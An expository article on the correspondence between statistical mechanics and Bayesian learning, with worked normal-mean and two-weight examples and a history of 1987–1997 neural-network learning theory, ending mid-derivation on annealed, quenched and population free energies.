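# Thermodynamics and Bayesian learning in singular models: what the correspondence says and where it fails

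## Bayesian learning and statistical mechanics: the basic correspondence

Bayesian learning fits a statistical model to data by assigning a probability to every setting of the model's parameters, whereas other methods pick a single best setting. Statistical mechanics explains the bulk behavior of matter, such as its pressure or heat capacity, by assigning probabilities to the microscopic arrangements of its particles. Both use the same formula, which gives each setting or arrangement a weight that falls exponentially as some quantity grows, then divides by the sum of all the weights so that the probabilities add to one. That quantity is energy divided by temperature in statistical mechanics and the misfit between model and data in Bayesian learning.

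The comparison has two main origins. One is Edwin Jaynes's 1957 suggestion that statistical mechanics is a special case of a more general theory of inference, which *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) recounts. The other is the theory of spin glasses, which are magnets whose atoms interact through fixed random forces. In *Spin glass theory and its new challenge*, Mézard (2023) explains how machine learning problems take the same mathematical form, with the data in the role of the fixed random forces.

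Some parts of the correspondence are identities that follow from the definitions in a line or two of algebra. Others hold only approximately, or only for models with a unique, sharply determined best parameter, which neural networks generally lack.

### Likelihood, prior, posterior and evidence

A statistical model gives a probability p(x|w) to each possible observation x once the parameter w is fixed. The parameter may be one number or a list of billions. For n independent observations X₁, ..., Xₙ, the product of their probabilities, read as a function of w, is the likelihood. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so it is easier to work with the average negative logarithm, the empirical loss:

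L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(Xᵢ|w)

The likelihood is then exp(−nL_n(w)). Logarithms are natural, so losses are in nats. The population loss L(w) is the expectation of L_n(w) under the true distribution of the data, and K(w) is L(w) minus its minimum.

Before seeing data, the modeler chooses a prior φ(w), a probability density that expresses which parameters are plausible. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and normalizes:

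p(w|data) = φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)) / Z, with Z = ∫ φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)) dw

The left-hand side is the posterior. The constant Z is the evidence, or marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the observed data after averaging over the prior. Statisticians use it to compare models, since a model with high evidence predicted the data well without first fitting its parameters to them.

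Much of what follows also uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is the average, under p, of log(p/q). It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The divergence from posterior to prior measures how much the data have narrowed the range of plausible parameters. If the data ruled out part of the parameter space and left a fraction f of the prior mass, with its shape unchanged, the divergence would be −log f. Ruling out half the prior mass would therefore give log 2, about 0.69 nats.

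### Energy, temperature and free energy

A physical system in contact with surroundings at temperature T can occupy various states w, each with an energy E(w). In equilibrium it follows the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−βE(w)), where β = 1/T is the inverse temperature in units that set Boltzmann's constant to one. At low temperature the system is almost always in its lowest-energy states, and as the temperature rises the probability spreads over more states. The partition function Z is the sum of exp(−βE(w)) over all states, and the free energy is −T log Z.

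The entropy S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ measures how widely the probabilities pᵢ are spread over states, and it equals log k when k states are equally likely. The free energy satisfies F = U − TS, where U is the average energy, so a system can lower its free energy by occupying states of lower energy or by spreading over more states.

For example, a system at temperature 1 with two states, of energy 0 and 1, has weights 1 and 0.368, so Z = 1.368 and F = −ln Z = −0.313. The states have probabilities 0.731 and 0.269, so the average energy is 0.269 and the entropy is 0.582. The average energy minus the entropy is −0.313, which equals F.

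### The dictionary

Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, gives a table that pairs terms from statistical mechanics with terms from Bayesian learning, from the random interactions of a magnet to the free energy. A longer table by LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, adds the quantities that physicists derive from the partition function. The table below combines the two and uses Watanabe's scale for the energy.

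| Statistical mechanics | Bayesian learning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| State of the system | Parameter w | Definition |
| Frozen random interactions (quenched disorder) | The data | Definition |
| Energy of a state | nL_n(w), minus the log-likelihood | Definition |
| Weight of a state before energy counts | Prior φ(w) | Definition |
| Inverse temperature | Exponent β on the likelihood, or the sample size n | Definition for β, analogy for n |
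| Boltzmann distribution | Tempered posterior (the ordinary posterior at β = 1) | Definition |
| Partition function | Evidence | Definition at β = 1 |
| Free energy | −log Z | Definition, up to a factor |
| Lowest energy, averaged over the disorder | n times the minimum population loss | Approximation |
| Average energy U | Posterior average of nL_n(w) | Follows from Z |
| Entropy S | Minus the divergence from posterior to prior | Follows from Z |
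| Heat capacity | β² times the posterior variance of nL_n(w) | Follows from Z |

The tempered posterior is proportional to φ(w) exp(−βnL_n(w)), which raises the likelihood to the power β. It is the prior at β = 0 and the ordinary Bayesian posterior at β = 1. As β → ∞, it concentrates on the maximum-likelihood parameters.

The rows with the status "definition" only rename things, so they need no large sample and no assumption about the model. They do not describe how to find the posterior, which has the Boltzmann form whether or not a training procedure ever comes close to it. The partition function Z is a probability of the data only at β = 1. For any other exponent, it generally does not integrate to one over all possible datasets, as a probability density must.

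LaMont and Wiggins pair the average lowest energy with the entropy of the true distribution, which is the minimum population loss when the model contains the truth. An expansion in their appendix shows that this match is approximate, because the best-fitting parameter partly fits the noise in the sample. In a well-behaved model with d parameters and sample size n, the lowest empirical loss averages about d/(2n) below the true entropy. The corresponding gap in total energy is about d/2, which does not vanish as n grows.

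### Splitting the free energy into energy and entropy

The most useful identity in the dictionary takes two steps. Divide the posterior by the prior and take logarithms:

log [p(w|data)/φ(w)] = −nL_n(w) − log Z

Then average both sides over the posterior. The left-hand side becomes the divergence from posterior to prior. On the right, −log Z does not depend on w, so averaging leaves it alone. Rearranging gives

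F = −log Z = (posterior average of nL_n) + (divergence from posterior to prior)

This holds for every dataset, every sample size and every model with a finite evidence. If U is the first term and −S the second, it is the free energy formula from physics, F = U − TS, at T = 1. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) writes out the same algebra and credits earlier observations by Zhang and Grünwald. The paper starts from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error on new data of predictors drawn from a distribution over parameters. The goal in that setting is to minimize the sum of average loss and divergence. The posterior is the distribution that does this, and the minimum is −log Z.

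The entropy in this identity is never positive, whereas the entropy of the two-state system was 0.582. They differ because the two-state calculation gave each state a weight of one, for a total of two, while a prior must have total weight one. If each state instead gets prior probability one half, Z halves and F rises by log 2 to 0.380. The average energy stays at 0.269, so the entropy drops to −0.111, which is minus the divergence from the Boltzmann distribution to the uniform prior. Posterior entropy therefore measures spread relative to the prior and is at most zero.

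### One parameter, one hundred observations

A one-parameter model illustrates the split. The n observations come from a normal distribution with unknown mean w and variance 1, and their average is x̄. The prior on w is standard normal, and the true value of w is 0.

It helps to measure energy from the true parameter, that is, to subtract nL_n(0) from the energy of every w. This leaves the posterior unchanged and lowers the free energy by the same amount. At n = 100 the amount averages about 141.9 nats, which is the randomness of the observations themselves, and no model can predict it away. The remaining energy is

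n[L_n(w) − L_n(0)] = nw²/2 − nwx̄

Completing the square in the integral for Z gives

F = ½ log(n + 1) − n²x̄²/(2(n + 1))

The free energy is random because x̄ is. With n = 100 it is 2.31 if the sample mean happens to be exactly 0, and 0.33 if the sample mean is 0.2. Over repeated datasets x̄² averages 1/n, so the average free energy is

½ log(n + 1) − n/(2(n + 1)) = 2.308 − 0.495 = 1.813 at n = 100

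The two parts come from the posterior, a normal distribution with mean nx̄/(n + 1) and variance 1/(n + 1). Averaging the energy first over the posterior and then over datasets gives −n/(2(n + 1)²), or −0.005. The standard formula for the divergence between two normal distributions gives

½ [log(n + 1) − 1 + 1/(n + 1) + n/(n + 1)²] = 1.817

and the sum is 1.813, within rounding. The same formulas at other sample sizes give:

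| n | Average free energy | Energy | Divergence from posterior to prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.097 | −0.125 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.744 | −0.041 | 0.786 |
| 100 | 1.813 | −0.005 | 1.817 |
| 10,000 | 4.105 | −0.00005 | 4.105 |

Almost all of the free energy comes from the entropy term, which measures how far the prior has narrowed. Watanabe's review shows that the average free energy, with the energy measured this way, equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution of the whole sample to the model's predictive distribution for it. Because the mean was not known in advance, the model's expected log loss over a hundred observations is therefore 1.81 nats higher than that of the true distribution. Discarding all but 16 percent of the prior mass would add the same amount.

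The energy is close to zero because two effects nearly cancel. The center of the posterior fits the sample better than the true parameter does, which lowers the energy by 0.500 on average. The width of the posterior raises it by 0.495, since most parameters in a spread-out posterior fit worse than its center. If we measured energy from the best-fitting parameter instead of the true one, the average would be 0.495 and the divergence would still be 1.817. The near-zero energy therefore depends partly on the choice of reference point, but entropy dominates with either choice.

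LaMont and Wiggins solve the same model, but their formula gives ½ log 101, or 2.31, at n = 100. The figures differ because they draw the true mean at random from the prior instead of fixing it at 0, where the prior density is highest. A true mean w₀ adds nw₀²/(2(n + 1)) to the average free energy. Averaged over the prior, this term equals 0.495, which is the difference between the two figures.

### Conventions that cause confusion

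Definitions of the free energy differ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses −log Z and cautions that this differs from the variational free energy, which is an upper bound on −log Z. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, also expand −log Z itself, though they allow any loss function in place of the negative log-likelihood and call the exponent a learning rate. Watanabe divides −log Z by β, as physicists do, and LaMont and Wiggins divide it by n. From here on, F means −log Z unless otherwise noted.

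Watanabe's and Levine's definitions of free energy agree at β = 1 but can differ considerably at other temperatures. In the normal-mean model with n = 100 and β = ½, for example, −log Z averages 1.72 and −(1/β) log Z averages 3.44. The physicist's version, −(1/β) log Z, has the advantage that F = U − TS holds at every temperature, whereas with −log Z the identity becomes F = βU − S.

The choice of temperature matters more. Only the product βn appears in the exponent −βnL_n(w), so it is natural to treat the sample size as the inverse temperature. *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics* does this, describing the evidence as a partition function at temperature 1/N, where N is the sample size. LaMont and Wiggins follow it, arguing that Bayesian statistics recognizes only β = 1 and that a small sample leaves many parameters plausible, much as a high temperature leaves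 many states occupied. They grant that β is convenient because it varies continuously.

But halving β and halving n have different effects, even though both halve βn. In the normal-mean model at n = 100, halving β to 1/2 gives an average free energy of 1.72, as above. Halving the sample to n = 50 and keeping β = 1 gives 1.48, although βn is 50 in both cases. The results differ because changing n changes the dataset, and therefore L_n, while changing β only reweights a fixed dataset. They would agree if L_n were the noiseless population loss.

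The discrepancy affects every quantity obtained from a derivative. LaMont and Wiggins define average energy as the change in −log Z when the sample grows by one observation. They identify this with leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores a model on each data point after fitting it to the others. This measures prediction, whereas the posterior average of L_n measures fit to data already seen. Their entropy therefore differs from minus the divergence from posterior to prior, though both are legitimate quantities. At n = 100, with the true mean at 0, the first is about −1.32 and the second about −1.82.

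Another convention includes the prior in the energy, as in *High-dimensional inference* (2020), where the energy is minus the sum of the log-prior and the log-likelihood. This leaves the free energy at β = 1 unchanged but divides it differently between energy and entropy. *Free Energy Minimization* (2020) writes the same −log Z as the average of this kind of energy minus the ordinary Shannon entropy of the posterior. For the normal-mean model at n = 100, the energy then contributes 0.92 and the entropy term 0.89, a nearly even split, whereas in the earlier split almost all of the free energy came from the entropy term.

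The earlier split is safer to interpret because the Shannon entropy of a continuous variable depends on its units. Expressing w in units a hundred times smaller changes the even split to 5.53 from energy and −3.72 from entropy, with the same total, but leaves the divergence from posterior to prior at 1.82.

Including the prior in the energy also changes the effect of temperature. *Partition function approach to non-Gaussian likelihoods* (Kuntz, von Campe and colleagues, 2024) raises the product of likelihood and prior to the power 1/T, so increasing T flattens both. The tempered posterior instead approaches the prior as T increases, because its exponent applies only to the likelihood. The paper uses a separate exponent to vary the influence of the data alone.

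### Regular and singular models

The size of the entropy term depends on the shape of the loss near its minimum, although the identities above do not. Watanabe calls a model regular, for a given true distribution, if a single parameter value minimizes the population loss and the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) is positive definite there, so that the loss curves upward in every direction. Otherwise the model is singular.

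The normal-mean model is regular. Its K(w) is w²/2, a bowl with its lowest point at the true mean and second derivative 1.

The model becomes singular if the mean of the observations is instead the product ab of two parameters, with the true mean still 0. This is about the simplest possible linear network, with one weight feeding into another. Now K(a, b) = a²b²/2, which is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best parameters form two crossing lines. At every point on these lines the loss is flat in at least one direction, and at the origin, where they cross, every second derivative is zero. Larger networks also have flat directions, because if the weight leading out of a hidden unit is zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without changing the output.

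LaMont and Wiggins use a narrower definition, under which a model is singular where different parameters give the same distribution and no change of coordinates can fix this. The two definitions usually pick out the same models, but they differ for models such as a normal distribution with mean w³. Each w gives a different distribution, so the model is not singular by LaMont and Wiggins's definition. Watanabe's definition counts it as singular when the true mean is 0, because K(w) = w⁶/2 then has no curvature at w = 0.

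In the two-weight model, the posterior can spread along the crossing lines with almost no increase in energy. As the sample grows, the region it occupies therefore loses prior mass more slowly than in a regular model with two parameters. The learning coefficient measures the rate of this loss. In a regular model, it equals half the number of parameters.

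## 1987 to 1997: neural network learning as a Gibbs distribution

In 1987 the physicists Paolo Carnevali and Stefano Patarnello trained networks of logic gates to add binary numbers. They used simulated annealing, an optimization method that makes random changes to the wiring and sometimes accepts one that increases the number of errors, but does so less often as it lowers a temperature setting. At a fixed temperature, the method samples wirings from a Boltzmann distribution whose energy is the number of errors. For very small networks, they worked out the statistical mechanics exactly. They found that learning occurred as a phase transition and that the easy tasks were those with high entropy, meaning that many different wirings can perform them.

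The temperature in that work was a setting of the training algorithm. Most networks learn by other methods, such as backpropagation, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. Applying a Boltzmann distribution to these networks required a different argument, which a group at Bell Laboratories found in statistics.

### Why the weight of a network is exponential in its error

A network that fits its training examples may still do badly on new ones. *Predictions and Generalization in Layered Networks* (1989), a Bell Laboratories paper, addresses this problem. Because any single network is difficult to analyze, the paper studies a statistical ensemble, a probability distribution over all networks with the same structure. The remaining task is to assign each network a probability.

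Levin, Tishby and Solla (1989), in *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks*, derived the Gibbs distribution by requiring that minimizing training error and maximizing likelihood select the same network. The training error is the sum of e(xᵢ, w) over n independent examples, where e(x, w) is the error of the network with weights w on example x. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities p(xᵢ|w) over the same examples.

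Suppose that p(x|w) depends on the network only through its error, so that p(x|w) = h(e(x, w)) for some decreasing function h. Networks with equal total error must then have equal likelihood. If one network has errors of 1 and 1 on two examples and another has errors of 0 and 2, both total 2, so h(1)² must equal h(0)h(2). In other words, h must fall by the same factor between 0 and 1 as between 1 and 2. Applying the same reasoning to errors of every size leaves only the exponential:

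p(x|w) = exp(−βe(x, w)) / z(β)

A function such as 1/(1 + e) fails the test. It gives the two networks likelihoods proportional to 1/4 and 1/3, so maximum likelihood would select the second network even though both have the same total error.

Multiplying these probabilities over the examples, and then by a prior φ(w), gives the Gibbs distribution (another name for the Boltzmann distribution):

p(w|data) = φ(w) exp(−β Σ e(xᵢ, w)) / Z

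The normalizing factor z(β) must be the same for every network. If it varied with w, the maximum of the likelihood might not be at the minimum of the error. Bilbro and Van den Bout (1992), in *Maximum Entropy and Learning Theory*, note that the condition holds for networks with real-valued outputs and squared error, because the area under a normal curve does not depend on its center. For other error functions it is an extra assumption. When the condition holds, the Gibbs distribution is exactly the Bayesian posterior for a particular model of the noise. The probability of the data, or evidence, is then Z divided by z(β)ⁿ, not Z alone.

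Levin and her coauthors measured generalization by the probability that the trained ensemble assigns to a new example. They connected this measure to minimum description length, the principle that the best model gives the shortest encoding of the data. The 1990 journal version of *A Statistical Approach* used the measure to choose a network architecture for the contiguity problem, a task that depends on the number of unbroken runs of ones in a string of bits.

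### What the temperature meant

With squared error, exp(−βe) is a normal curve with variance 1/(2β). The temperature 1/β is therefore twice the noise variance that the model assumes in the outputs, and this interpretation doesn't require thermal fluctuations in the network. Bilbro and Van den Bout set the temperature from the average training error at which training stops. A target squared error of 0.01 gives β = 50 and a temperature of 0.02.

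They also worked out when a higher temperature improves prediction. Their example is estimating a constant from noisy measurements, starting from a narrow prior centered on the wrong value. With few measurements, the best target for the training error is the squared distance between the prior mean and the truth, minus the noise variance. If the prior mean is off by 1 and the noise variance is 0.25, training should stop at an error of 0.75, because a lower error makes predictions worse. If the difference is negative, overtraining is not a danger.

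Bilbro and Van den Bout mainly argued that the theory needs no physics. If we know only the prior and the average training error of the networks that a training procedure produces, Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy selects, among the distributions with that average error, the one closest to the prior in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Solving for it with Lagrange multipliers gives the Gibbs distribution again, with β as the multiplier for the error constraint.

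The first derivation assumes a noise model, while the second assumes that the outcome of training depends much more on the training error than on the details of the procedure. Bilbro and Van den Bout tested the second assumption on networks of 20 units that learn a probability density by moving toward the samples. They trained 5,000 of these networks on sets of 40 samples. The theory predicted a typical error on new data of 0.017 when the training error was 0.01, and 0.021 when it was 0.02. They judged the results qualitatively correct, with considerable scatter, and found that the theory failed when there were fewer samples than units.

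### Exhaustive learning

A counting argument shows why generalization needs an explanation. A rule that assigns yes or no to every string of 30 bits has 2³⁰ entries, about 1.07 billion. A thousand examples fix a thousand of these entries and leave the rest undetermined, so 2 to the power 1,073,740,824 rules fit the examples perfectly. Hertz, Krogh and Palmer (1991), in *Introduction to the Theory of Neural Computation*, point out that a network of reasonable size can represent only a tiny and special subset of these rules.

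Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990), in *Exhaustive Learning*, turned that observation into a formula for the learning curve, the average success rate as a function of the number of examples. If we draw weights at random from the prior and discard every network that gets any training example wrong, the remaining networks follow the Gibbs distribution at zero temperature. Let g be the generalization ability of a network, the probability that it agrees with the target on a random input, and let ρ₀(g) be the distribution of g over random networks before training.

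A network of ability g survives one random example with probability g. On average, then, each new example multiplies the share of networks at ability g by g, after which the distribution has to be normalized again:

ρₙ₊₁(g) = g ρₙ(g) / ∫ g′ ρₙ(g′) dg′

Applying the recursion n times gives a distribution proportional to gⁿρ₀(g). The average ability after n examples is

Gₙ = ∫ gⁿ⁺¹ ρ₀(g) dg / ∫ gⁿ ρ₀(g) dg

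The whole learning curve therefore follows from a distribution that is fixed before training begins. The formula is approximate because it divides one average by another instead of averaging the ratio. Hertz and colleagues expect it to be accurate when there are few examples compared with the number of possible inputs.

For large n, only the networks near g = 1 matter. If ρ₀ has a gap there, so that no network falls between perfection and some lower ability, the error shrinks exponentially. Without a gap it shrinks much more slowly. Write ε = 1 − g for the error rate and suppose that ρ₀ is proportional to ε^(r−1) for small ε, which means that the share of random networks with error below ε is proportional to ε^r. For small ε, gⁿ is close to exp(−nε), and the average error becomes

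∫ ε^r exp(−nε) dε / ∫ ε^(r−1) exp(−nε) dε = r/n

The factor exp(−nε) is a Boltzmann weight with the error rate as energy and the sample size as inverse temperature. The exponent r, which sets the size of the 1/n tail, is the same kind of quantity as the learning coefficient.

Two simple families of distributions give exact curves. In the first, half of the random networks are perfect and half have an ability of 0.9. In the second, ρ₀(g) is proportional to [g(1 − g)]^(r−1), which gives an average error of r/(n + 2r). This distribution is symmetric about one half, as it should be if a network and the same network with its output reversed are equally likely.

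| Examples n | Error with a gap of 0.1 | Error, no gap, r = 1 | Error, no gap, r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 0.019 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 0.010 | 0.045 |

For a real network, r depends on the geometry of the weights. A perceptron is a single unit that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of d inputs. If its input vectors point in all directions equally often, its error rate is the angle between its weight vector and the target's, divided by π. The share of weight directions within a small angle of the target is proportional to that angle raised to the power d − 1, so r = d − 1 and the formula predicts an error of about (d − 1)/n. More careful averaging over the data keeps the 1/n form but changes the coefficient.

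For most networks nobody could calculate ρ₀. Schwartz and his coauthors estimated it by exhaustive enumeration for a small Boolean problem, deciding whether a string of 9 to 11 bits contains two or more clumps of ones. They compared the curve from the formula with a direct calculation of the average ability. Hertz and colleagues report that numerical errors in the estimated ρ₀ caused some quantitative differences between the curves, but that both had the same shape and approached perfect performance exponentially.

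The formula describes networks drawn at random from those that fit the data, and backpropagation might favor some over others. Cohn and Tesauro, in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, checked whether networks trained by backpropagation show the two kinds of tail. Networks with 50 binary inputs learned to report whether most were 1, and their error fell exponentially as the training set grew from 40 to 500 examples. When the inputs were real numbers between 0 and 1 and the networks had to report whether their sum exceeded 25, the error fell as 1/n. A harder pair of tasks that needed hidden units gave the same contrast, though the exponential curve was less clear.

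This agrees with the theory's two classes of curve but does not confirm its explanation of them. Cohn and Tesauro's preliminary search found no gap near perfect performance in the majority task. They suggested that backpropagation might avoid the nearly perfect networks, which would create an effective gap. If it did not, either the theory did not apply to backpropagation or the exponential curve had another cause.

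### The Occam factor

Exhaustive learning compares networks within one architecture. In 1992 David MacKay used the evidence to compare architectures, along with different strengths of weight decay, the penalty that keeps weights small. The calculation replaces the posterior by a normal distribution around its highest point, w*. If A is the matrix of second derivatives of minus the log posterior at w*, then

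Z ≈ exp(−nL_n(w*)) × φ(w*) (2π)^(d/2) (det A)^(−1/2)

The first factor measures how well the best parameters fit the data. The rest is the Occam factor, named after the principle of preferring simpler explanations. With one parameter and a flat prior, it is roughly the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. A flexible model that fits the data only within a small part of its prior parameter range therefore has a small Occam factor, which penalizes its complexity even though nobody has added a penalty by hand.

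In the normal-mean model with n = 100 and a sample mean of 0, the Occam factor is 1/√101, or 0.0995. Its negative logarithm is the entire free energy of 2.31, since the best parameter is also the true one. The free energy is larger than the divergence from posterior to prior, 1.81, because MacKay's split includes the average energy of a spread-out posterior in the Occam factor.

The inverse noise variance in MacKay's framework plays the same role as β in the Bell Laboratories theory, but MacKay chose it by maximizing the evidence. MacKay found that the evidence correlated well with performance on new data when the models were well matched to the problem. A poor correlation indicated bad assumptions, for instance about the prior on the weights.

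### Learning curves from the crossing of entropy and energy

The physicists based their learning curves on unproven approximations. Computer scientists had proved bounds, but the standard ones used the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension (a measure of how many patterns of answers a class of functions can produce). Because those bounds hold for every distribution of inputs, they can be far too pessimistic for a particular one. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (journal version 1996), combined the two approaches for finite classes of functions that contain the target.

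A function with error rate ε agrees with the target on n random examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Adding up this probability over all functions with error above some threshold bounds the chance that any of them survives. Haussler and his coauthors grouped the functions into shells of equal error. If a shell contains Q functions, its contribution to the sum is

Q(1 − ε)ⁿ = exp[log Q + n log(1 − ε)]

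The logarithm of Q is an entropy, and −n log(1 − ε) acts as an energy. Many bad functions may fit the data at errors where the entropy is larger than the energy, but the expected number is close to zero where the energy is larger. As the class and the sample grow together at a fixed ratio, the entropy and energy become continuous curves in ε, and the largest error at which they cross is an upper bound on the error of every function that fits the data. The bound therefore applies to any algorithm that reaches zero training error, whether or not it samples from a Gibbs distribution.

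Their main example is the Ising perceptron, whose d weights can only be +1 or −1. When d = 100, the shell with error 1/4 contains at most e^41.6 perceptrons, and each example removes on average a quarter of those remaining. After 100 examples, the expected number left can still be as high as e^12.9, or about 400,000. After 200 examples, it is at most e^−15.9, so almost certainly none is left.

Doing this for every shell gives a bound on the error that drops suddenly from about one quarter to zero at n = 1.448d. A nonrigorous replica calculation from physics puts the actual transition, for a perceptron drawn at random from those that fit the data, at n = 1.245d. The bound's transition is about 16 percent higher. The simplest bound, which uses only the total number of functions, guarantees perfect learning only when n is of order d^(3/2).

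The entropy curve can also depend on the target. Haussler and colleagues considered rules on d binary variables that answer yes when every variable in a chosen subset equals 1. If the true rule always answers yes, each example rules out about half of the remaining variables, and learning is complete after roughly log₂ d examples, or 10 when d = 1,024. If the true rule always answers no, the error declines gradually.

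The method requires knowing the input distribution, and it covers only finite classes of functions. With infinitely many functions the sum diverges, because it counts nearly identical functions as separate chances of failure. The method therefore does not apply directly to a network with continuous weights.

### Counting distinguishable distributions

When parameters are continuous, unlike in finite classes, it is unclear how to count models that differ only slightly. In *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics* (1997), Balasubramanian proposed counting only the distributions that can be distinguished using a sample of size n. Two parameters count as indistinguishable if n times the divergence between their distributions is below a fixed constant.

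For a normal distribution with unknown mean w and variance 1, the divergence between means w and w′ is (w − w′)²/2. If the constant is 1/2, means within 0.1 of each other are indistinguishable at n = 100, so an interval of width 0.2 counts as one distribution. The range from −1 to 1 then holds 10 distinguishable distributions at n = 100 and 100 at n = 10,000. In a model with d parameters, the number grows as n^(d/2).

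Giving each distinguishable distribution equal prior weight leads to Jeffreys' prior, whose density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, J. This matrix measures how quickly the distribution changes with the parameters. The advantage of Jeffreys' prior over a flat prior is that it does not depend on how the model is parameterized.

With this prior and 1/n as the temperature, Balasubramanian expanded −log Z around the best-fitting parameter ŵ, as physicists expand a free energy at low temperature:

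−log Z = nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n − ½ log(det J / det I) − log[(2π)^(d/2)/V] + terms of order 1/n

Here I is the matrix of second derivatives of L_n at ŵ, and V is the integral of √det J over all parameters. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalizes the number of parameters. The third favors models in which many distinguishable distributions lie close to the truth, a property Balasubramanian called robustness. The fourth favors models that cover less of the space of distributions. The last three terms sum to minus the logarithm of MacKay's Occam factor, written so that they do not depend on the choice of coordinates.

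Balasubramanian also defined the "razor" of a model by replacing the empirical loss in Z with the population loss. The paper calls this a quenched approximation, although in the terminology used here minus the logarithm of the razor is a population free energy. The razor is much easier to analyze than Z because its energy doesn't depend on the sample. Balasubramanian expected phase transitions in n, with simple and robust solutions dominating for small samples and more accurate solutions for larger ones, but left examples to future work.

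### Degenerate minima

Both expansions assume a regular model, but researchers knew that neural networks are not regular. Hertz and colleagues explain that permuting the hidden units, reversing the signs of all the weights around a unit, or scaling up the weights into a saturated unit has almost no effect on the output. They describe the resulting flat valleys and plateaus mainly as a problem for training, which can stall on a plateau for a very long time. But flat regions also have volume, which determines the entropy term.

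The formulas fail even for the two-weight model from the previous section, in which the observations have mean ab and variance 1. The Fisher information matrix has determinant zero at every point, because two parameters describe a family with only one degree of freedom. Jeffreys' prior is therefore zero everywhere, and no constant can normalize it.

MacKay's formula gives an answer, but a wrong one. Put independent standard normal priors on a and b and suppose that the sample mean is exactly 0. The posterior peaks at the origin, where the data contribute no curvature at all, so the matrix A comes entirely from the prior and the Occam factor is 1. For this dataset one can reduce the exact evidence to a single integral and compare, again measuring energy from the true distribution:

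| n | Exact free energy | Normal approximation at the peak | (d/2) log n with d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.41 | 0 | 4.61 |
| 10,000 | 3.15 | 0 | 9.21 |

The normal approximation includes no cost for narrowing the prior, while counting parameters overstates the cost about threefold.

Balasubramanian recognized the difficulty and proposed a remedy from physics, the method of collective coordinates. One chooses new parameters, some of which run along the set of minima, integrates over those separately, and applies the usual expansion to the rest. Balasubramanian thought such degeneracies especially likely when the true distribution lies outside the model, and again left worked examples for later. In the two-weight model, the minima are degenerate even though the true distribution lies inside the model. The remedy works along either of the two lines of minima away from the origin, but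 it fails where they cross, because no smooth change of coordinates can turn the two lines into one.

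## 1990 to 1992: random data as quenched disorder, and three ways to average the free energy

The free energy of a model depends on which dataset was drawn. Balasubramanian's razor removed that dependence by putting the population loss in the exponent. Physicists studying neural networks around 1990 had two other ways to remove it, both from spin glass theory. The three methods give different free energies, and one of them can give a free energy that does not reflect the model's complexity at all.

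### Frozen atoms and fixed examples

A typical spin glass is a nonmagnetic metal with a few magnetic atoms scattered through it at random. Each magnetic atom has a spin that can flip, and each pair of atoms has lower energy when their spins are equal or when they are opposite, depending on the distance between them. *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023) explains that at low temperature the atoms take far longer to diffuse than an experiment lasts, so the spins settle into equilibrium while the forces between them stay fixed. Physicists call such disorder quenched, after cooling hot metal so fast that its structure freezes. *Annealed averages in spin and matrix models* (2022) defines disorder as annealed if the interactions can also change to lower the free energy. Simulated annealing, the optimization method in the previous section, uses the word in a different sense.

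The physicist Elizabeth Gardner applied this picture to learning in the late 1980s. Earlier work had treated the activity of the neurons as the fluctuating state and their connections as fixed. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) describes Gardner's step as doing statistical mechanics on the connections, with the training examples as the quenched disorder. The examples fit this role because they stay fixed while the weights change during training.

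In a magnet, the fixed disorder also determines which quantity to average. A large sample can be treated as many smaller blocks, each with its own random arrangement of atoms. If the forces across the boundaries are negligible, the blocks' partition functions multiply, so their free energies add. The free energy of the whole sample is therefore close to the number of blocks times the average of −log Z for a block. The average of Z has no such relation to the free energy of the sample. For Bayesian learning at β = 1, the average of −log Z is also the expected log loss on the whole data set.

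### Three free energies and their order

Let ⟨ ⟩ stand for an average over datasets of size n from the true distribution. Measuring energy from the best parameter w₀, as in the normal-mean example, gives

Z = ∫ φ(w) exp(−βn[L_n(w) − L_n(w₀)]) dw

| Free energy | Definition | Treatment of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Annealed | −log ⟨Z⟩ | Data and parameters vary together |
| Quenched | −⟨log Z⟩ | Data stay fixed while the parameters settle |
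| Population | −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−βnK(w)) dw | Data enter only through the expected loss |

The annealed value is at most the quenched value, which is at most the population value. Both bounds follow from Jensen's inequality. The average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, and the inequality reverses for a concave function.

The logarithm is concave, so ⟨log Z⟩ ≤ log ⟨Z⟩. Changing the signs gives

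−log ⟨Z⟩ ≤ −⟨log Z⟩

which is the inequality between annealed and quenched. *SETOL* (2025), a theory of layer quality in trained networks, describes the annealed approximation as treating Jensen's inequality as if it were an equality.

For the other half, let Z* be the partition function with K(w) as the energy, and let p*(w) = φ(w) exp(−βnK(w))/Z* be the corresponding posterior. Let D(w) be the amount by which L_n(w) − L_n(w₀) exceeds K(w) on a given dataset. Then

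Z/Z* = ∫ p*(w) exp(−βnD(w)) dw ≥ exp(−βn ∫ p*(w) D(w) dw)

because the exponential is convex. Taking minus the logarithm gives

−log Z ≤ −log Z* + βn ∫ p*(w) D(w) dw

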